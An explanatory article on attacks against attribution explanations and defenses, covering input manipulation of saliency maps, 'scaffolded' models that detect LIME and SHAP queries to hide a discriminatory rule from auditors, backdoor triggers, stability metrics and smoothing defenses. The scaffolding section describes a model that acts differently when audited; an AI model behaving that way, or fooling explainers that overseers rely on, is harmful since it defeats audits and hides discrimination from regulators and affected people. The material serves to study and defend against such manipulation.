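# Defenses that make attribution explanations robust to manipulation

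## What is an attribution explanation, and how can it be manipulated?

An attribution explanation, or attribution, gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction by a machine-learning model. A feature can be a word in an email, a column in a loan application or a pixel in a photograph. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's history. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one because it counts against the diagnosis. For an image, the scores can be shown as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. The method that computes the scores for a trained model is called an explainer.

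Attribution scores are useful because an accurate model can make its predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the attribution showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Developers use attributions to catch such problems. A doctor or a lender may use them to decide whether to trust a prediction, and an auditor (someone outside the model's owner who queries the model to check how it decides) can use them to look for discrimination. These uses all depend on faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes.

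### Explainers that read the network's gradients

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input, $f(x)$ for the model's score for the class it predicts, and $a_i$ for the attribution to feature $i$. The simplest explainer is the input gradient:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient with respect to feature $i$ is the rate at which the score would change if feature $i$ changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for gradient saliency maps. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

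The gradient only sees the immediate neighborhood of the input, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-feature network that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for instance an all-black image, to the real input:

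$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

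SmoothGrad deals with a different defect, which is that raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient jumps around at very small scales. They moved one image along a short path to a copy that no person could tell from the original. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly on the way. So they proposed averaging the gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the input:

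$$a_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues wanted legible pictures and were not considering attackers, but their observation about near-identical images nearly describes one kind of attack.

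### Explainers that only query the model

LIME and KernelSHAP need no access to the weights, so they can be used on any model, including a proprietary one behind a web form. They feed the model synthetic variants of the input, record its outputs, and fit a linear model to those outputs. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, chooses the linear model $g$ that minimizes

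$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is a synthetic input and $z'$ is its simplified description, for example a list of which original words are still present. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for synthetic inputs closer to the real one, as measured by the distance $D$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity to keep the list of features short. LIME creates synthetic inputs by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. For a table of numbers, a common method is to add random noise to every value.

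Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the regression and replaced LIME's hand-picked weights. They wanted the coefficients to equal Shapley values, a concept from cooperative game theory that pays each player the average of what they add to the team over every order in which the team could assemble. They proved that the regression gives exactly these values if the penalty is zero and the weights are

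$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is how many of them are present in the variant. With four features, a variant that keeps one or three of them has weight ¼ and a variant that keeps two has weight ⅛. When none or all are present the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up exactly to the gap between this prediction and the base value, the prediction to expect when no feature is known. The method is KernelSHAP; "SHAP" is the name for the wider family.

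Most models cannot accept a record with missing values, so KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from other records. It treats the features as independent, which they usually aren't, so a variant of a court record may describe a nineteen-year-old who has already served fifteen years in prison. Inputs unlike anything in the real data are called off-manifold, and LIME's random noise produces them too.

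None of these explainers can be checked against an agreed right answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to its method's assumptions. A strange-looking attribution is therefore weak evidence of tampering, since explainers disagree this much even without manipulation.

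### Input manipulation: same prediction, different map

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts the attacks by what the attacker changes. In an input manipulation, the attacker replaces the input $x$ with a very similar $x'$, so that $f(x') \approx f(x)$ but the attributions differ. In a model manipulation, the attacker keeps the input and replaces the model $f$ with one that makes nearly the same predictions on ordinary data but has different attributions.

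The best-known demonstration of input manipulation is *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019). Earlier work had shown that small perturbations could scramble a saliency map, and this paper showed that an attacker could choose the new map. Dombrowski and colleagues used VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. They tested six explainers, including the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, on 100 randomly selected images each. In every run, one photograph supplied a target map, and a second photograph received a barely visible change meant to give it that map. A picture of a dog ended up with the saliency map of a cat. In the paper's opening illustration, the target was a picture of a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated, and that sentence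 appeared in the map.

The network's classification stayed the same for every image, and the median change in its output was around $10^{-3}$, so its confidence hardly changed. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), and a smaller test on CIFAR-10 images also succeeded. They attribute the weakness to curvature, meaning how fast a network's gradient changes as the input changes.

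The attacker in this test could see everything inside the network but could change only the pixels. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that uses neither the architecture nor the weights. It relies on the system's explanations for the other classes, so publishing explanations may help an attacker. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that the prediction does not change "significantly" rather than that it stays fixed. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) reports that explanations can also be manipulated in detectors of fake audio while the verdicts stay the same and measured sound quality remains high. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports the same effect in models that combine images and text.

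Changing an explanation without changing the model's verdict can help an attacker when a person looks at the explanation before acting on the verdict. Someone who can tamper with an input would normally want a different verdict. Dombrowski and colleagues name a victim, a doctor who relies on a saliency map for a clinical decision, but no attacker. One possible attacker is someone who submits a recording to a fake-audio detector and controls the recording but not the detector. If a reviewer would dismiss a verdict that seems to rest on irrelevant background noise, the attacker could escape a "fake" verdict by altering the recording so that the map highlights that noise.

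### Model manipulation: the scaffolded model

In a model manipulation, the attacker is the model's owner. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a party that wants to use a discriminatory model for bail, parole or credit decisions. Before approving the model, customers and regulators may query it and use LIME or SHAP to see which features matter. If race ranks highest, they will probably reject the model.

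The owner exploits the explainer's off-manifold queries. Slack and colleagues plotted real records beside LIME's synthetic variants and found that the two groups lie in visibly different places, so a model can learn to tell an explainer's query from a real person's record. A scaffolded model does this, then applies the discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to everything that looks synthetic. LIME and KernelSHAP build their attributions mostly from the synthetic queries, so they describe the harmless rule.

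The main test used COMPAS, a data set from the news organization ProPublica on 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. It includes their criminal history, time in jail, demographic details and a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Slack and colleagues wrote a rule that predicted high risk if the defendant was African American and low risk otherwise. The harmless rule used a decoy, an invented feature with no correlation to race. On a held-out tenth of the records, the decoy replaced race as the most important feature in 100% of LIME's explanations. For one defendant, the LIME score for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked less often on KernelSHAP, where race was no longer the most important feature in 84% of records with one decoy and 67% with two. Slack and colleagues attributed this to the requirement that SHAP scores add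 up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features.

They repeated the test on two more data sets, one on crime in 1,994 US communities and one on 1,000 German loan applicants. The table gives the results with a single decoy. "Agreement" is the share of held-out records on which the scaffolded model made the same decision as the openly discriminatory rule.

| Data set | Sensitive feature | Lost first place in LIME's ranking | Lost first place in SHAP's ranking | Agreement, model built against LIME | Agreement, model built against SHAP |
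|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The last column matters for the owner's incentives. On the communities data, race no longer ranked first in any SHAP explanation, but the scaffolded model also departed from the discriminatory rule on a quarter of the records, presumably because it mistook real records for synthetic ones. It did not depart from the rule in the LIME attack. The discriminatory rule used only one feature, whereas real models mix many, so these figures are little evidence of how well an owner could hide a modest bias.

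Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe a realistic audit in which the auditor can send queries but gets back only the final decision, with no probabilities or information about the type of model. The owner controls the model completely but sees only the queries, and does not know when the audit will happen or which explainer the auditor will use. Not knowing the explainer may make manipulation harder. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and that models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

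The experiment remains a standard test. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet et al., 2025) replicated the COMPAS part before trying out defenses. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) rebuilt the scaffolded models to see whether measures of explanation quality would detect them, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) follows the 2020 setup on the same three data sets. Besides scaffolding a model, owners can fine-tune a neural network until its saliency maps mislead. An attacker who controls both the model and some of the inputs can also plant a backdoor, so that a hidden trigger in an input changes the explanation.

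### The families of defense

For gradient-based explainers, one family of defenses keeps the network unchanged and smooths the explanation, either by averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, or by computing the map on a smoother version of the network. Another family changes the network during training, either with a penalty on curvature or with adversarial training, which includes manipulated inputs in the training data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) adds indirect ways of lowering curvature. A defender can also average the outputs of several explainers, in the hope that an attack on one will miss the others, or look for a certificate, which is a proved bound on how much an attribution can change for any input change up to a stated size. Defenses against scaffolded models focus on the queries. Some make the synthetic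 inputs realistic enough that the model cannot distinguish them from real ones, and others test whether the model treats synthetic and real inputs differently. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether it is better to repair the explainer or the model. An auditor cannot make that choice because only the owner can retrain the model, and in the scaffolding case the owner is the attacker.

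## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

To test a defense, researchers compute the attribution for an input, change the input slightly, compute the attribution again and measure how much the two lists of scores differ. Papers use different measures and different changed inputs, and either choice can make the same defense look good or bad.

The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas in use and found that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity. Many papers instead report "sensitivity", for which a low value means a stable explanation, as *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) points out.

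### Comparing two attributions

Write $a$ for the attribution before the change, $b$ for the attribution after it, and $d$ for the number of features.

Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features in $a$ that are also among the $k$ highest in $b$. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it.

Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order, but it uses all of it:

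$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sign}(a_i - a_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(b_i - b_j)$$

Each pair of features adds 1 if the two keep their order and subtracts 1 if they swap. The result runs from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (same ranking), and unrelated lists score about 0.

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, even if one is much longer:

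$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality and suits saliency maps. It compares two maps patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score in the patch, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The SSIM for the whole map is the average over patches. *SAM* (2020), a study of how much attributions depend on the explainer's settings, used SSIM to compare heat maps that differed only in the explainer's random seed.

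Suppose a small change to the input turns the attribution (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) into (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15). The first two features have swapped scores, and so have the third and fifth.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 |
| SSIM (the five scores as one patch, constants set to zero) | 0.76 |
| Top-3 intersection | 0.67 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.20 |
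| Top-1 intersection | 0.00 |

The top two features are still the top two, so top-2 intersection is perfect. Kendall's correlation is only (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 because four of the ten pairs of features swapped order. Which score matters depends on what the reader does with the explanation. A loan officer who looks at the two main factors would see no change, but a lender who has to name the single main reason for a refusal would now name a different one.

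Papers can use the same name for different formulas. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs that keep their order, which gives the example a score of 0.6.

The two measures also disagree in real results. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, attacked the Integrated Gradients maps of twelve networks trained with defenses, and reported top-1,000 intersection and Kendall's correlation for each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network trained with a defense called ART had the lowest intersection of the twelve (70.4%) but the fourth-highest correlation (0.69). Either measure alone would give the wrong idea of how good ART is.

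Top-k percentages are also hard to compare across data sets, because unrelated lists overlap by chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so two random lists would share about a third of their top 1,000. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the chance level with $k = 100$ is 13%. Wang and Kong's undefended networks had overlaps of 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 32.2% on MNIST, but the MNIST result is better relative to chance.

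### Max-sensitivity

The measures so far compare two given lists. Max-sensitivity also covers the choice of the changed input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the attribution anywhere within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\| \Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x) \big\|$$

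$\Phi(f, x)$ is the attribution that the explainer $\Phi$ gives for model $f$ at input $x$. If the altered list in the example were the worst one within the radius, max-sensitivity would be 0.2, since four scores each moved by 0.1. The best possible max-sensitivity is zero, and there is no fixed upper limit.

An older alternative, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the distance the input moved. Yeh and colleagues avoided it because the ratio can be infinite for gradient explanations of common networks. These networks consist of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet, although the largest change in the attribution is still finite.

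Nobody can try every point within the radius, so Yeh and colleagues sample random points and keep the largest change they find. This is still the usual practice. *FRInGe* (2026) scales each map to length 1, draws ten random perturbations that move each input value by at most 0.02, divides each change in the map by the size of the perturbation, and reports the maximum. Scaling the maps prevents an explainer from improving its score just by producing smaller numbers. But dividing by the size of the perturbation makes the measure a sampled Lipschitz ratio, although it is called max-sensitivity, so its values can't be compared with those from 2019. *FRInGe* states that the result is a sampled approximation, not a worst-case bound.

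An attacker searches for the most damaging direction, and ten random draws in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost never come close to it. A low sampled max-sensitivity is evidence that ordinary noise won't disturb the explanation much, but only weak evidence that the explanation will withstand an attacker.

### Is top-k intersection too strict?

Top-k intersection is one of the most common measures in studies of attacks on saliency maps. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that it makes explanations look more fragile than they are. If every highlighted pixel moves one position left, a person sees the same map, but the intersection can drop to almost nothing.

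Their main evidence is that attributions score badly on this measure even when the only change to the image is random noise. They added noise to about 500 ImageNet photographs and computed attributions for a normally trained ResNet-50 network. Only 26% of the top 1,000 pixels survived for Integrated Gradients and 38% for the plain gradient. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 54% of the top 100 pixels survived noise and about 40% survived a deliberate attack published by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou in 2019, so noise did most of the damage that the attack did.

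This pattern does not hold on every dataset. On MNIST, top-k intersection was 75% after noise and about 40% after the attack, so there, at least, it separates the two reasonably well. After noise, it was 82% on both traffic signs and flowers.

Kamath and colleagues propose a locality-aware replacement called LENS. Let $S_k$ be the set of top-$k$ pixels before the change and $T_k$ the set after it. Let $N_w(T_k)$ be all pixels within $w$ positions of some pixel in $T_k$, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Then

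$$w\text{-LENS-prec@}k = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

An old top pixel counts as preserved if a new top pixel lies nearby, within a distance set by $w$. With $w = 0$ this is ordinary top-k intersection. A companion measure, LENS-recall, widens the old set instead of the new one. For rank correlations, each score is averaged with its neighbors before ranking.

With a window of one pixel in each direction ($w = 1$), the score under the Ghorbani attack rose from about 40% to above 90% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For one flower photograph, it rose from 14% to 37% with $w = 1$ and to 62% with $w = 2$. On the noisy ImageNet photographs, LENS-recall with $w = 3$ was 71% for Integrated Gradients, compared with the 26% above.

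Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the top pixels often cluster in one small region even when several parts of the picture matter. They therefore also select the top pixels greedily, with a minimum spacing between them. Combining this spacing with a two-pixel window raised the flower's score to 93%.

Some of this improvement may not be real, because a more lenient measure gives higher scores to all pairs of maps, including unrelated ones. If the top 100 pixels of an MNIST digit were scattered at random, two unrelated maps would agree on 13% of them under top-k intersection and on roughly 70% under LENS with $w = 1$, since a hundred 3 × 3 windows can cover most of a 28 × 28 picture. Real attributions cluster, so 70% isn't the exact baseline, but a score of 90% is much less impressive than it first appears. The spaced version has the same problem on ImageNet, where a thousand 7 × 7 windows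 can cover up to 49,000 of the 51,529 pixels.

A survey of human judgment doesn't settle whether LENS is a better measure than top-k intersection. Participants saw a flower with two attribution maps, one from the original image and one from a noisy or attacked copy, and said whether the maps fit the image and whether they differed. Kamath and colleagues report that 70.37% of the answers agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k intersection. But they counted an answer for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map, and counted every other answer for LENS. That included answers that called the maps different but both related to the image, and even those that preferred the altered map. Random guesses would therefore have counted mostly for LENS.

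They also redesigned the attack to lower the LENS score directly, but the new attack was weaker than the old one, even by top-k intersection. They conclude that attacking a locality-aware measure may need fundamentally different ideas, though it could equally be that this first attempt was poor.

The criticism of top-k intersection still seems right for photographs, where a drift of a few pixels rarely changes what a person would conclude. A paper that reports only top-k intersection should at least also report the score under random noise. LENS doesn't help with tabular data, though, because adjacent columns can mean different things. In a court record, the column next to "race" may be "age" or "number of prior arrests", so an explanation isn't stable if its top score moves one column over.

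### Making rank stability trainable

Some defenses train the network to keep its attributions stable. Training relies on gradients, but Kendall's correlation doesn't provide useful ones because it depends only on how the features are ranked. A slight change in a score usually leaves the ranking the same, so the gradient is zero, and when two features swap places the correlation jumps.

Earlier defenses trained on a substitute for Kendall's correlation, typically the distance between the attributions of the original and altered images (for example, the sum of the absolute differences). Wang and Kong show that this distance is a poor substitute. They altered one image in three ways that all put its attribution at the same distance, 0.7, from the original attribution, yet Kendall's correlation differed drastically between the three. Cosine similarity reflected these differences.

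Wang and Kong's theorem gives a partial reason. Take an original attribution and two altered versions of it, all with non-negative scores. Suppose the first version can be turned into the second through a series of steps, each of which swaps two scores or shrinks one, and no step increases the cosine similarity to the original. Then the first version's expected Kendall's correlation with the original is at least as high as the second's. Wang and Kong also ran a simulation with one fixed list of 10,000 numbers and a thousand random lists, in which cosine similarity and Kendall's correlation rose together.

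So they add a cosine term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is an existing loss for training on manipulated inputs, $\tilde{x}$ is the manipulated version of $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathrm{IG}$ is Integrated Gradients, and $\lambda$ weights the new term. This term has a usable gradient and falls to zero when the two attributions point in the same direction.

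The guarantee holds on average over many possible attributions and can fail for a particular one. The first list in the worked example and (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01, 0.00) rank the features identically, so their Kendall's correlation is 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.80. The altered list in the example had a higher cosine similarity, 0.93, but a Kendall's correlation of 0.2. The assumption of non-negative scores is also restrictive, because Integrated Gradients gives negative scores to features that count against the prediction.

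### Which inputs count as similar?

All of this assumes that the changed input is similar enough for its attribution to stay the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that researchers judge similarity by eye or by numerical distance, while the network may process the two inputs differently. When they added noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. If the network's prediction changes, a faithful attribution ought to change too.

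Attack studies partly deal with this by requiring the same predicted class. Kiourti and colleagues also limit how much the network's raw score for that class may change. For each image, they train a small generative network to produce variants within that limit and report the average distance between the variants' attributions and the original's.

Kiourti and colleagues tested their stability measure on an accurate and an inaccurate network trained on the same data. An existing sensitivity measure, which compares each input with nearby training examples, ranked Integrated Gradients last for stability on a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy and fourth on one with 56.9%. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks, which they take as a sign that it captures weaknesses of the explainer rather than the network.

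That is useful for choosing between explainers, but less useful for judging a defense that retrains the network, because such a defense is supposed to improve the network's contribution. Their limit of 5 on the change in the raw score is also generous. If the scores for the other classes stayed fixed, a shift of 5 would change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150, and few people would call that output unchanged.

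### Why a perfect score can be worthless

An explainer that returned the same list of scores for every input and model would be perfectly stable. Top-k intersection would be 100%, Kendall's correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM would all be 1, and max-sensitivity would be 0, provided the scores within the list differed. If every feature had the same score, there would be no ranking to compare. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) has gaps in its plots where flat attributions left the correlations undefined. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is the best possible one by their own measure, so they report max-sensitivity together with a measure of faithfulness.

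## Does smoothing an explanation protect it?

The easiest defenses to adopt leave the trained network unchanged and alter only how the attribution is computed. The network's predictions stay the same, so these defenses don't reduce accuracy, and the owner can add them to a system already in use. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) note in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that most work on noisy and unstable saliency maps takes this approach. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose attack gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, proposed one such defense, along with a theorem about why their attack works.

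### Why the gradient jumps

Most image classifiers of that period consisted largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so $\text{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network of ReLUs is therefore made of linear pieces that meet at creases, and its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the creases.

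The smallest useful example is a network that outputs the larger of two features:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At the input (0.50, 0.49) the gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. At (0.49, 0.50) the gradient is (0, 1), so the second feature does. The output is 0.50 both times, and neither feature changed by more than 0.01. This network has one crease, but a large image classifier has millions of ReLUs, so an attacker is likely to find many creases close to any photograph.

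### Rounding off the kinks

Softplus is a rounded version of the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the number $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is. The bend gets wider and gentler as $\beta$ shrinks, and with a large $\beta$ softplus is almost identical to a ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the attribution on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces every ReLU. They call this β-smoothing and found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. The original network still makes the predictions.

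In the example, the smoothed gradient is $(1 - s,\ s)$ with $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_2 - x_1)})$. The table shows how the same small move affects it.

| Network | Gradient at (0.50, 0.49) | Gradient at (0.49, 0.50) | Cosine similarity of the two | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Softplus, β = 1000 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
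| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.65 | 0.503 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.99995 | 1.188 |

At $\beta = 1000$ the attribution still flips, and at $\beta = 1$ it hardly changes. But the two features swap ranks in every row, because the larger feature always gets the larger share of the attribution. Top-1 intersection is 0 and Kendall's correlation is −1 at every level of smoothing, so smoothing doesn't help a lender who must name the main reason for a refusal.

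The last column shows why the smoothed network can't replace the real one for predictions. At $\beta = 1$ it outputs 1.188, while the real network outputs 0.50. Because the smoothed network is a different function, its attributions can also be wrong about the original. At (0.9, 0.1), they assign 31% of the credit to the second feature, although a small change to that feature has no effect on the real output.

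### The curvature bound

An attacker who wants to keep the prediction fixed has to stay on the surface of inputs that share one output. In the ReLU example, the surface for an output of 0.50 runs up from (0.50, 0) to a corner at (0.50, 0.50), then left to (0, 0.50). The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns as much as the surface bends, and at the corner it turns by 90 degrees at once.

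Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound for softplus networks. Let $h(x) = \nabla g(x) / \|\nabla g(x)\|$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature in that neighborhood, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

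The proof starts from the slope of softplus, which changes at a rate at most proportional to $\beta$. The network's second derivatives are therefore at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the sizes of the weights in each layer. The curvature of the surface equals the second derivative divided by the length of the gradient, so the theorem must assume that this length never falls below some minimum. Integrating the curvature along the path from $p_0$ to $p$ then limits how far the gradient can turn.

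For the two-feature network, the sharpest bend is $0.71\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the bound on how much the move in the table can change the scaled gradient is 0.01, and the actual change is also 0.01. With $\beta = 100$, the bound is 1.04 and the actual change is 0.84. With $\beta = 1000$, the bound is about 13, which sets no limit because two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2.

That last case is probably the normal one for real networks. The constant $C$ contains products of weight sizes over all the layers, and in a network as deep as VGG-16 such a product can be enormous. So the theorem explains why lowering $\beta$ should help, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could change a particular map. Researchers working on certificates try to supply such numbers. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expected something similar to hold for explainers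 that pass relevance scores backwards through the layers, and left the proof to future work.

### SmoothGrad as a defense

SmoothGrad also rounds off these kinks, by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. In the two-feature example, each noisy copy has a gradient of (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature is larger after the noise is added. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, within the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the average over very many copies is about (0.52, 0.48) before the move and (0.48, 0.52) after it.

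Dombrowski and colleagues proved a link between the two methods for a network with a single ReLU, $g(x) = \text{relu}(w^\top x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x - \epsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta / \|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2}$$

The left side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and noise drawn from $p_\beta$. The right side is the gradient of the softplus version of the network. The distribution $p_\beta$ looks similar to a normal distribution and gets wider as $\beta$ gets smaller, so heavier noise corresponds to a gentler bend in softplus. The two sides are equal because the slope of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, and averaging that step over the noise gives the cumulative distribution of $p_\beta$, which is the slope of softplus.

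The proof assumes that the noise has the same distribution along $w$ as along each single feature. For independent noise of this shape, that is exactly true only if $w$ has just one nonzero entry. Otherwise, the two sides of the equation are close but not equal. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues claim only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes one of each per noisy copy, typically with 10 to 50 copies. SmoothGrad's output is also random. With ten copies, the average in the example is a count out of ten. Its typical error is 0.16, about four times the 0.04 shift that the move causes.

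Both methods leave the strength of the smoothing to the user. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that people set SmoothGrad's noise level by hand or by rule of thumb, and that some speckle remains afterwards. Their method, AdaptGrad, adapts the noise. More smoothing isn't always better. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, the explanation kept getting more stable, but its faithfulness first improved and then got worse.

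### How well smoothing held up

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested smoothing on images manipulated by an attacker who did not expect any defense. For all six explainers, lowering $\beta$ moved the map away from the attacker's target and back towards the original. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

They then attacked the smoothed explanations directly, which is a much better test. They ran 100 targeted attacks on plain, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed maps, using $\beta = 0.8$ and ten noisy copies for SmoothGrad. In most cases the manipulated smoothed map resembled the target less than the manipulated plain map did, even though the attack had changed the images at least as much. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad did about equally well. β-smoothing also made all six explainers harder to manipulate.

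I'd take this as good evidence that smoothing makes an attacker's job harder, with two reservations.

The attack scores measure how close the map came to the attacker's target. A map that missed the target could still have moved far enough from the original to mislead a doctor. The attack on β-smoothed maps also used fewer optimization steps, at most 500 for five of the six explainers, compared with 1,500 for five of the six in the original attack. A smooth network may need fewer steps, but the results don't show what a longer attack would achieve.

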